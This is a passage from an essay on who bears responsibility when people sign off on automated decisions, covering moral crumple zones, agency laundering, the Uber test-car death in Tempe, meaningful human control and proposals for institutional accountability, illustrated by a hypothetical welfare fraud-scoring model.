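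A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older version of a product, like the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. Similarly, an organisation can keep a person visibly involved in a process after that person has lost the power to affect it. Brennan-Marquez and his co-authors describe a clerk at a motor vehicle office who refuses to register a car because the owner has his insurance card on his phone rather than on paper. The owner thinks a good argument might persuade her, but she has no authority to make an exception.

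When the apparent decision-maker isn't the real one, decisions are harder to contest, because people appeal to someone who cannot help them. The cleaner may spend an hour explaining her employer's late payroll records to a caseworker who isn't allowed to act on the explanation. The mismatch also distorts public debate about automation. Voters who see caseworkers confirming every flag may believe that people decide who loses income support, and may never discuss whether they want a model to do so. Faux automation misleads people in the opposite direction, so they complain about software when a hidden worker made the mistake.

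Brennan-Marquez and colleagues don't object to every human face on an automated process. Many patients, for instance, want a person to deliver a grave prognosis. They also admit that influence and its appearance come in degrees, which a table with four boxes cannot show. The caseworker falls between the boxes in the top row. She has some influence because she can reject a flag, but the cleaner probably thinks she has much more freedom than her quota and the override rules allow.

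### Agency laundering

An organisation that benefits from such a misunderstanding may be doing something wrong in its own right. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare it to a criminal who mixes illegal cash with the takings of an honest business so that nobody asks where the money came from. Someone who launders agency mixes his own decisions with the actions of another person, or of a machine or procedure, so that nobody asks him for his reasons. On their definition, a person or organisation does this when five conditions hold together:

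1. It is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It ensures that some other person, process or entity is part of the cause of what happens in that area.
3. It attributes morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, to what that other party does.
4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the results itself.
5. It therefore fails to account adequately for events for which it is responsible.

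Their first example involves no technology. The chair of a university department wants to abolish a subfield and has the power to do so, but wants to avoid a quarrel with the people who teach it. The chair appoints a committee of colleagues who are certain to vote for abolition, then tells the losers that the committee decided. In a second version, the chair can also predict the vote, but appoints the committee because of a belief that the department should be governed democratically. The second chair isn't laundering anything, because the only act that needs explaining is the decision to let a committee decide, and the chair can explain it honestly.

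Rubel and colleagues mostly discuss cases in which software takes the place of the committee, but after considering Elish and Wagner they conclude that a human in the loop can serve the same purpose. Suppose the benefits office writes to the cleaner that "an experienced member of staff has reviewed your claim". The office is responsible for benefit decisions and has made the caseworker part of the cause. Its letter implies that her review was careful, which draws attention away from the threshold and the quota that managers set. If the office tells the cleaner nothing more, he or she never learns why the system treated a late record as a sign of fraud, and all five conditions hold.

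The office could avoid the charge of agency laundering without restoring the cleaner's payments. A letter that explained the threshold and the data rules would be enough, because it would give her something to dispute. Agency laundering is therefore a narrower complaint than the other three, since it concerns only whether an organisation dodges questions about its choices. An office that answers them frankly can still have made bad choices or given its reviewers too little time.

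### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the driving system and to take over in an emergency. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it.

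The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed what had come before those six seconds. According to its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, labelling her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Under Uber's design, each change of classification made the system disregard its record of her earlier movements. It therefore kept treating her as stationary, or as travelling along the next lane, when she was walking into the car's path.

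The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent stops. The system did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe. Uber relied on the driver to deal with such situations.

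The Volvo also came with factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled while its own system was driving. Uber said the two systems were incompatible, according to Streetsblog USA. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the staff in each test car from two people to one, Fortune (2019) reported, while General Motors' affiliate Cruise used two. The NTSB found that removing one person left the other with more to do. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Managers could check whether drivers were watching the road by reviewing recordings from a camera inside the car, but they rarely did.

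According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was that Vasquez failed to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of its drivers, and its failure to address automation complacency, the loss of attention common in people who supervise a machine. They also included Arizona's insufficient oversight of the tests and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The agency does not assign fault or blame, so "probable cause" is not a verdict on who was responsible.

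Prosecutors did have to decide whom to blame. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that they charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide and declined to bring criminal charges against Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone, which made a crash a matter of time.

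The two sides also disagreed about what she was looking at. Authorities said she was streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, while she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. If her lawyers were right, Uber's working arrangements may have contributed to her distraction.

The outcome fits Elish's account in one respect, since the person nearest to the crash was the only one who faced criminal punishment. Elish, who wrote before the case ended, noted that Tempe's police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault. But blaming Vasquez did not protect the technology very well. According to NHPR, Uber pulled its self-driving cars out of Arizona, the governor barred it from further tests there, and other companies had to slow their own plans. Uber's choices did not stay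 hidden either, because the NTSB published its findings more than three years before the sentencing. The nearest person can therefore be the only one punished even when other people's decisions are public.

Vasquez's job also differed from the caseworker's. She had to watch a road on which the car usually needed no help, and act within seconds when it did. The caseworker receives a prompt for every case and can set a flag aside to think about it, if her quota allows. Wandering attention therefore explains Vasquez's failure better than it explains a hasty confirmation. Because Vasquez had no output to approve, her lapse also left no record of her agreeing to anything, whereas a sign-off leaves a record that looks like a considered decision. The Tempe crash is therefore useful evidence about who gets punished, but it provides little evidence about whether a signature conceals other people's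 choices.

### Deliberate shields and unplanned ones

Two hypothetical benefits offices both have caseworkers review the model's flags. In the first, a manager writes in a private memo that complaints will stop at the caseworkers as long as they confirm each flag. In the second, managers sincerely introduce the review as a safeguard but raise the daily quota a little every year, until nobody has time to read a file. The caseworkers end up in the same position, though only the first office planned it.

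Both offices would have a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, because she says the operator may come to bear the blame "accidentally or intentionally". She distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because it arises from the structure of the system. Nobody needed to plot against the Air France pilots for the certification rules to leave them as the only possible point of failure. Intent also makes no difference to the harms that Brennan-Marquez and his co-authors describe, since the cleaner misunderstands the caseworker's power in both offices.

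Wagner is more suspicious of motives. He warns that companies can use humans to evade legal safeguards, and he treats a reviewer's heavy liability as a sign that she may be there mainly to bear it. Still, the gap he finds in the law lets careless offices avoid the safeguards as much as scheming ones. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether someone can launder agency by accident. Their definition seems to allow it, but the two department chairs differ mainly in why they appointed the committee, which suggests that intent accounts for much of the wrong.

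Uber looks more like the second office. It had technical reasons for the braking delay and for switching off the Volvo's system, and the NTSB traced the company's failures to an inadequate safety culture. Nothing in the agency's findings suggests that Uber employed Vasquez to take the blame for a crash.

Intent affects how harshly to judge an organisation. The office with the memo deceived claimants and exploited its own staff, while the other was at first only careless. But both have to repair the review. If managers keep the quota after learning that caseworkers no longer have time to read the files, they are doing so deliberately and can't use carelessness as an excuse.

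### Whether the driver's negligence changes anything

Vasquez could have watched the road. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact, and it ruled out fatigue, inexperience and ignorance of the system as factors. Her control was limited, but a person who neglects a task within her power deserves blame for it. Defenders of individual responsibility can say that the crumple zone metaphor understates her responsibility, because a car's crumple zone only absorbs the force of a crash and Vasquez helped to cause one. They can say the same about a caseworker who confirms flags without opening the files.

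One answer is that Uber gave her a task at which people predictably fail. Wagner cites research in which drivers needed around ten seconds to regain basic control from an automated car and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. Those figures don't settle the matter, because Uber required its drivers to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel so that they could take over quickly. But few people can keep this up, and the NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This makes her failure easier to understand and perhaps less blameworthy, but she is still at fault because she chose to have a phone in view.

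A better reply accepts that the driver was at fault but denies that this reduces anyone else's blame, since blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between her and Uber. Rubel and colleagues make the same point about Facebook, whose automated system let advertisers target users in antisemitic categories. The users who created those categories acted wrongly, but we can conclude little from that about Facebook's own responsibility for the system. The point is even stronger for Uber, because a second person in the car and automatic brakes are there in case the driver fails, so her failure is a poor excuse for Uber having removed them.

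This reply also narrows the critics' claim. In Tempe, their complaint is mainly that nobody else faced a criminal charge, and less that Vasquez answered for something she couldn't control. That complaint also calls for some caution, because a prosecutor needs sufficient evidence against each defendant, and a decision not to charge a company doesn't show that its employee was punished too harshly. The critics have a stronger case when the final reviewer did her job properly, because an inquiry that names only her hasn't identified anyone who was at fault. Even if she was careless, the inquiry still has to examine the people who set the quota and chose the data, or the next cleaner with a late-filing employer will lose her payments in the same way.

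## The view that reviewers need real control

Advocates of meaningful human control think the caseworker can fairly be held responsible for what she signs, but only once the benefits office has made changes such as cutting her quota, letting her telephone employers and dropping the form she has to fill in when she rejects a flag. They agree with the critics that a signature alone proves very little, but they think the office can fix a weak review.

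The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments insisted that people should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force. It became popular before anyone had worked out what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered a philosophical account that they meant to cover civilian systems too. They argue that a person doesn't control a process just by taking part in it. She may be able to influence one step but not a more important one, or she may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Even if her actions contribute a lot to the outcome, she may not have control if she doesn't understand what the system can do.

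### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. A man with severe agoraphobia may see that he ought to help someone in the street but be unable to go out, so his way of deciding doesn't respond to the reason he recognises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the way its users decide, and ask whether people and machine together meet similar conditions.

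Their first condition, tracking, is that a system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether the system would have acted differently if those facts had been different. They give the example of an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so the classifier learned to detect snow. It sorted new photographs correctly, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

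The fraud model makes a similar mistake with the cleaner. The office wants to stop payments to people who conceal earnings, but the model responds to a mismatch between a claimant's report and the payroll records. The two often occur together, as wolves and snow did, but the cleaner got a high score without concealing anything. However, the caseworker is part of the system too. She and the model together respond to the right reason if she can telephone the employer, learn about the late filing and reject the flag, but not if the data rules or her quota prevent the call. One mistake doesn't prove that control is missing, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

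A system can also track one reason and miss another. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes later work by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio that separates reasons close to an action from more distant ones. In the benefits office, the close reason is to flag claims whose records disagree, and the distant reason is to pay people what the law entitles them to. The office can fail at the second even if the model does the first perfectly.

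The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who helped design it or operates it, understands it, and is in a position to take responsibility. Philosophers often illustrate tracing with a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to several people. A pilot should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency. If she neglects the check, she may be responsible for a later accident she could no longer prevent. But she also relies on engineers and inspectors, and if they failed in their duties, the responsibility may trace back to them.

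The cleaner's loss traces to the caseworker if she knew what the score measures and how often late records cause false flags. If nobody told her, it may trace to the manager who knew about the late records. If nobody at the office or the developer understood how the model treats late records, the condition is not met.

These conditions concern control over the system, not the caseworker's own control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the relevant reasons may be those of designers or legislators, and tracing requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain. The fraud system could therefore satisfy both conditions because of a well-informed manager, even if the caseworker only clicks. They also don't claim that control makes a system good, so the system could be under meaningful human control and still serve an unjust policy. To show that the signer can fairly answer for the decision,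 advocates of this view also need to say what she herself must have.

### What the reviewer must have

*Meaningful human control* (2021) notes that tracking and tracing are high-level requirements, and that designers still have no general list of the properties that would satisfy them. Three other works come closer to such a list for the reviewer.

Wagner proposes seven criteria for telling a real review from quasi-automation. They are the reviewer's time, her qualifications, her liability, the support she receives, how far she must adapt to the system, her access to information, and her authority to change the result. He gives Facebook's outsourced content moderation as one example of a bad review. The moderators had a few seconds for each item, poor pay and usually no legal training. Software chose which complaints reached them, and other software checked their answers for consistency.

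Two of Wagner's criteria need careful handling. He treats heavy liability as a sign that the reviewer is there to take the blame, but he also thinks that people with more agency should accept more liability. These claims are compatible if the warning sign is liability out of proportion to the reviewer's power. He also says a reviewer who very rarely disagrees with the machine probably lacks agency. But if only two flags in a hundred are wrong, a perfect caseworker confirms the other 98. A low override rate is a reason to inspect the review, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer lacks agency.

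In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this if and only if she meets four conditions. Causal power means she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means she knows enough about the situation, including what she can do about it. Self-control means she can choose any available course and carry it out, which also requires a job that lets her stay attentive. Fitting intentions mean she wants to reduce the risk.

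Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions (power, knowledge and self-control) are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A caseworker who meets all three but enjoys punishing claimants would be responsible without being effective. If they are right, an office cannot have a responsible signer without also having most of what makes her review effective. Their argument is conceptual, however, and only tests of reviewers' accuracy can show how many errors a reviewer who meets the conditions catches.

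Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available, the reviewer can detect it, and she interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that she can act and that the action is feasible at the time. These distinctions help to locate a fault, and each kind of fault needs a different repair. For example, the date the employer filed its records might be missing from the caseworker's system, on a screen she never opens, or visible to her but misread because she doesn't know that late filing is a common innocent explanation.

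The three lists overlap, and the table groups their conditions. The checks are examples of what the benefits office could do.

| Condition | What it demands of the organisation | How to check it | Corresponding terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over the result | Let the caseworker reject a flag without a supervisor's consent, and continue the payments when she does | Follow a sample of rejected flags and see whether the payments continued | Wagner: agency. Sterz and colleagues: causal power. Gaube and colleagues: capability, feasibility |
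| Information | Show her the records behind the flag and how often such flags are false | Watch whether she can find the cause of a flag | Wagner: access to information. Sterz and colleagues: epistemic access. Gaube and colleagues: availability, detection |
| Competence | Train her in the benefit rules and the model's usual errors | Give her old cases with known answers | Wagner: qualification. Sterz and colleagues: epistemic access. Gaube and colleagues: interpretation |
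| Time and attention | Set the quota by how long a proper check takes, and provide breaks and support | Time some full checks and compare them with the quota | Wagner: time, support. Sterz and colleagues: self-control |
| Suitable aims | Reward correct decisions, including correct rejections | Read the appraisal rules and ask staff what gets them into trouble | Sterz and colleagues: fitting intentions |
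| Tools that suit the reviewer | Design the screen around her task | Count the extra steps that a rejection takes | Wagner: adaptation |
| Proportionate liability | Limit her liability to what she could have prevented | Compare past penalties with the powers of the people who paid them | Wagner: liability |

Good intentions are the hardest of these conditions for an office to secure. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. If the office has met the other conditions and the caseworker still confirms the cleaner's flag without opening the file, she has little excuse.

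### The drone experiment

Giving a reviewer more freedom doesn't always produce better decisions. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, 274 participants handled ten emergencies with six, four, two or one action available. They watched a 40-second video of each flight, and near the end an alarm signaled a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and they had up to seven seconds to decide. The support system always left the correct action available, except in the last emergency, when nothing could prevent a crash.

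Over the first nine emergencies, the single-option group decided faster and, as expected, was the most accurate, since its members could select only the right action. Cutting the choice from six actions to four or two made no significant difference to speed or accuracy.

After the crash, participants rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. Only the single-option group felt less responsible. All the groups rated the developer's responsibility similarly, so the people who felt less responsible did not simply pass the blame to the developer. The researchers didn't ask about the organisation that employs the overseer.

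Organisations often add a person to an automated process so that someone can take responsibility, but in the experiment, overseers felt least responsible under the design that produced the best decisions. When they had two or more actions to choose from, they felt responsible again, but the gain in accuracy disappeared. Faas and colleagues therefore question whether human oversight should be compulsory when a safer design leaves the overseer nothing to decide.

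Following Sterz and colleagues, Faas and colleagues argue that oversight based on pseudo-choices, where the extra option changes nothing, is neither effective nor morally responsible and shouldn't satisfy legal requirements such as those in the EU's AI Act. A designer could be tempted to add such an option to avoid the dilemma, since people with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six. Participants with one action already had a pseudo-choice, because they could reject that action. Across all groups, people rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. The benefits office would create a pseudo-choice if its only alternative to "confirm" were "review later", which returned the same flag to the caseworker the next morning.

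Nobody could have prevented the crash in the last emergency, so the people with six actions had no more control over it than the people with one, yet they felt more responsible. An office therefore cannot learn whether its caseworkers have real control by asking whether they feel responsible. The support system was also perfectly accurate, which no fraud model is. If a real system greyed out the right action, a reviewer left with one option could only take the wrong action or refuse to act.

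### What a real review costs

Meeting the conditions in the table is expensive. Suppose the caseworker handles 60 flags in an eight-hour day, or one every eight minutes. If a proper check with a telephone call takes 40 minutes, she can handle only 12, and the office needs five caseworkers to clear the same queue. It must also train them continually because, as Gaube and colleagues point out, people who rely on AI get less practice at the work they are supposed to oversee. An office that bought the model to save staff may find that a real review uses up the saving. It might then keep the quick review or abandon the model.

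The office's savings may be smaller than they look if it hasn't counted appeals, repayments and the harm to people like the cleaner. It could also have caseworkers review only the uncertain claims. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a model gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, that answer is applied automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. In the benefits office, the caseworker would receive only the claims for which the set included both fraud and honesty, so she would have more time for each. But nobody would review the other claims, including those for which the model's only answer was wrong.

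Paying for more caseworkers doesn't fix a bad threshold. Suppose managers lower the threshold, and 60 more flags arrive each day, 50 of them against honest people. Even if the office hires enough caseworkers to reject all 50, investigators will have gone through those people's affairs for nothing, and another 50 will arrive the next day because the threshold is still too low.

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) makes the related criticism that research on human oversight usually concentrates on the professional who uses the system, and pays too little attention to whether the person subject to the decision can question and reshape it. AI systems help to define what a decision is about before anyone makes it, for instance by turning need into a predicted cost or opportunity into an eligibility threshold. A well-equipped caseworker may save the cleaner's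 payments, but the cleaner still has no say in whether a late record should count as a sign of fraud.

### Power to stop or change the system

Advocates of real control can reply that the objection about thresholds defines oversight too narrowly. Sterz and colleagues include adjusting a system's parameters in their definition of oversight, and a threshold is a parameter. Gaube and colleagues describe at least three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or halts single outputs. In systemic oversight, people look at many cases together and may retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

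One of their examples is a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist who finds an error corrects that patient's report. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many reports, a committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the conditions it gets wrong. In the benefits office, caseworkers would record why they rejected each flag. If late payroll records kept coming up, someone with the authority would stop the model from flagging mismatches until the records were complete. This would protect far more claimants than a slower review of each file, and might cost less.

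Whoever holds this power has to use it for the right purpose. Some of the border police Wagner describes could refine their search software. They could, for example, add whether a passenger had paid for the ticket in cash, then count how many more smugglers they caught. They had real influence over the system, but they used it after the searches, so it didn't help the traveller they had already stopped. They also measured success by the number of smugglers caught.

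The reply also shifts some responsibility to managers. If only a manager can raise the threshold or suspend the model, the manager is responsible for leaving the system unchanged. The caseworker is responsible for the flags she could check and for reporting the faults she found. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say operators have a duty of this kind, to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do. If the caseworker reports that it doesn't and the manager ignores her, her sign-off is poor evidence that she is responsible for the next false flag.

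Dividing oversight between people can also bring back the problem of many hands. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between the two and concluded that the roles needed to be defined more clearly. The benefits office could have the same problem if caseworkers assumed that managers were watching for patterns while managers assumed that caseworkers would catch each error. The office would have to write down who can suspend the model, how many false flags of one type require that person to consider doing so, and who takes over when that person is away.

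## The view that institutions should answer instead

Even if the benefits office cut the quota, showed caseworkers the payroll records and protected them when they rejected flags, advocates of institutional responsibility would still say that the office and the developer should answer for the cleaner's lost income. They argue that those organisations chose to score claimants, so an inquiry should first examine whether the office had good grounds to use the model and to expect caseworkers to catch its errors, and then how carefully a caseworker read the file.

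### Forty-one policies and two flaws

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in public agencies. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment the algorithm gives a particular output, as when the caseworker confirms a flag. Twenty-three of the documents are laws or bills, and eight are official guidance. The other ten, which include manuals and court rulings, concern tools that American courts and child welfare workers use to score risk. The survey therefore covers official thinking in general, not only laws in force.

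Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Fourteen emphasise that a person must keep discretion over the final decision. The remaining seven acknowledge that a person's involvement can be superficial and require it to be "meaningful".

Green first argues that these policies don't work. Bans on solely automated decisions have the token-reviewer loophole that Wagner described, and in most high-stakes public decisions a person already has the last word. Discretion helps only if people can tell good outputs from bad ones, and the experiments he reviews suggest that they usually can't. None of the documents defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that it involves authority to override, an understanding of the algorithm, and attention to all the relevant information. Green thinks each of these is either unlikely to improve decisions or very hard to achieve.

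This challenges the advocates of real control, whose conditions for a fair sign-off include much the same elements. If Green is right, the office could pay for a proper review and its caseworkers could still miss false flags. He allows for exceptions. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a child welfare tool's errors, and some experiments got better results by making people decide before seeing the algorithm's suggestion.

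His second criticism is that requiring oversight makes a bad algorithm look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to show judges a score that may not change any. If the court distrusted COMPAS, it should have examined the tool.

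Oversight also shifts blame down to the people who operate the system. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief said that facial recognition had not failed, yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly but holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they put such a system into use.

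This second criticism would apply even if new evidence showed that reviewers catch errors reliably. A caseworker who caught every false flag still could not settle whether the office should be scoring poor people for fraud at all, and her success would make that question harder to raise.

### What an agency would have to prove

Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm before they use it. He doesn't want to ban all algorithms or let them run without human reviewers.

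In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision. Green would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the algorithm became. For other uses, the agency has to consider how far the decision depends on individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed tests of accuracy and fairness for the task, and outsiders can inspect its code, training data and how the developer built it. The tests should be stricter when the stakes are higher.

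If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can leave most of it to the algorithm, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may use the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit. On this test, the benefits office might use software to find claims whose records disagree, which takes little judgment, but deciding whether a disagreement justifies stopping someone's income takes much more.

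The report must also show that people can oversee the algorithm. Green suggests testing this in laboratory experiments, first with lay volunteers and then with practitioners, before the agency uses the algorithm on real cases. The benefits office could give its caseworkers old claims, some with late payroll records, and count how many of the algorithm's false flags they rejected. If they accepted most of the false flags, the office could not call its caseworkers a safeguard. After adopting the algorithm, the agency would keep monitoring how people use it, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

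In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and it may not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves. Green takes his local model from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want. The city council discusses the report at an open meeting and accepts or rejects the proposal. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how its final rule responds to them.

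The caseworker can still be held accountable. Green says operators' accountability should depend on whether the agency should have been using the algorithm and whether anyone could reasonably expect them to oversee it.

Amsterdam tried something close to the first stage with Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for investigation. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, the city tested the model for bias and found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. Its developers adjusted the training data and ran a pilot on real applications in 2023. The model then wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Because of these results, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the project.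 The city had run the pilot despite opposition from an advisory council that included benefit recipients. The case supports Green's demand for evidence, but also his view that the public needs a power to refuse.

That power can also end the use of a tool that works. Flint, Michigan, used machine learning to find defective water pipes. According to *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), the tool was highly effective, but the city dropped it in 2018 under community pressure and went back to human judgment, which found far fewer of the bad pipes. A public vote on the benefits model might reject a good model or keep a bad one, so voters need to see the test results.

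### What the person is there for

An office must decide what its caseworkers' job is before it can test whether they do it. According to Crootof, Kaminski and Price's *Humans in the Loop* (2023), lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what that person's job is. The three law professors distinguish nine roles, which one person may combine. The right-hand column below applies these roles to the benefits office.

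| Role | Purpose | The caseworker's version |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and fit the result to the individual | She finds the late payroll record and rejects the flag |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | She processes claims by hand during a breakdown |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | She explains to the cleaner why the payments stopped |
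| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as a person | She hears the cleaner's account |
| Accountability | Give people someone to hold liable or blame | Her name is on the file |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | The office mentions her in its annual report |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Payments cannot stop overnight for thousands of people |
| Warm body | Preserve a job | Her union keeps her post |
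| Interface | Help people to use the system | She enters the cleaner's details and translates the jargon |

Each role requires different powers. A caseworker who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who only explains decisions must understand the model but doesn't need the power to overrule it. One who only absorbs liability needs no power at all. Crootof and her co-authors use Elish and Tim Hwang's term "liability sponge" for a person who bears the legal and moral consequences of decisions she could not affect. They think a person can legitimately take the accountability role only if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision.

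Organisations and professionals also have reasons to misdescribe the human reviewer's role. Professionals who want to keep their jobs may claim that they are needed to correct errors, and Crootof and colleagues doubt that designers will ever admit to wanting a "liability sponge", a person who absorbs legal liability for the system. They suggest that regulators apply lighter scrutiny to an organisation that states the reviewer's role and defends it well. If an organisation refuses, regulators could fine it or presume bad faith.

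Their best-known criticism concerns what they call the "MABA-MABA trap". The letters stand for "men are better at, machines are better at", an old way of dividing work by listing the strengths of each side. A caseworker and a model can do worse together than either would alone, because they affect each other. A lawmaker might expect the pair to be fast, consistent and sensible, since the model reads thousands of records in seconds and treats like cases alike, while the caseworker understands context. But if managers set the quota to match the model's speed, the caseworker has no time for context, and if she rejects a few flags on a whim, the office loses the model's consistency too.

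Crootof and colleagues give examples from aviation and the navy. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing at first blamed the pilots, but investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. Boeing had misled the American aviation regulator about that system, so the pilots' training materials didn't cover it adequately. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering without realizing it. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

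Crootof and colleagues chose these accidents, which all involve physical machines, to illustrate a pattern, so the accidents don't show how often it occurs in offices. They do show why the three want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, including the software, its screens, the operators' training and the organisation around them. Their models are the American rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They concede that regulation this heavy may not be warranted everywhere. Unlike Green, they take no common position on which decisions to automate, and they say this is partly because they disagree with each other.

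### A right to a good machine decision

If the quality of the system matters most, a claimant might be better off with a right to a good system than with a right to a human reviewer. Huq examines whether people should be able to demand a human decision from the state and finds no general justification for it. Human decisions are not always more accurate, and people's reasoning can be as hard to inspect as a machine's. His "tentative" proposal is a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

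In statistics, a score is calibrated if the frequencies it predicts match what happens. Huq uses the term more broadly, calling an algorithm well calibrated if it does not rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards of performance. He adds that lawyers still have to work out when such an algorithm also satisfies due process, privacy and equality, so the definition is unfinished. Meeting industry standards is also a weak guarantee when the industry's products are usually poor, and Huq says that many of the tools governments now use are highly flawed.

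He limits the proposal to decisions that the state makes in large numbers and for which it has enough past data to make useful predictions. He thinks welfare decisions and bail predictions qualify, but not decisions with a moral component or those where nobody can define or measure what the machine should predict. The fraud model does not clearly meet that last requirement, because it learned from investigators' accusations.

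In 2020 Huq saw no strong empirical support for the fear that people defer too much to machine-learning tools, but by 2022 Green thought the support was ample. Both nevertheless move away from the individual reviewer. Huq argues that if people do defer too much, frequent audits would be one way to deal with it, and that a safeguard may be too erratic if it depends on individuals asking for a human. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, is also puzzled that lawmakers want to put people into the loop when, as she reads the evidence, automation works well in fields such as health care and transport.

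Huq also thinks that, because people choose the data and design the model, a demand for a human decision is a demand about when people exercise judgment. Human judgment was part of the cleaner's case from the start, but she wants some of it to come after the system has processed her claim.

The proposed right would give a person affected by a decision grounds for complaint against the office even if the caseworker did nothing wrong. But she would have to show that the training data were flawed, and she can't see them. Unless an auditor with access to many cases shows this for her, she may have no way to enforce the right.

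### When the institution is several organisations

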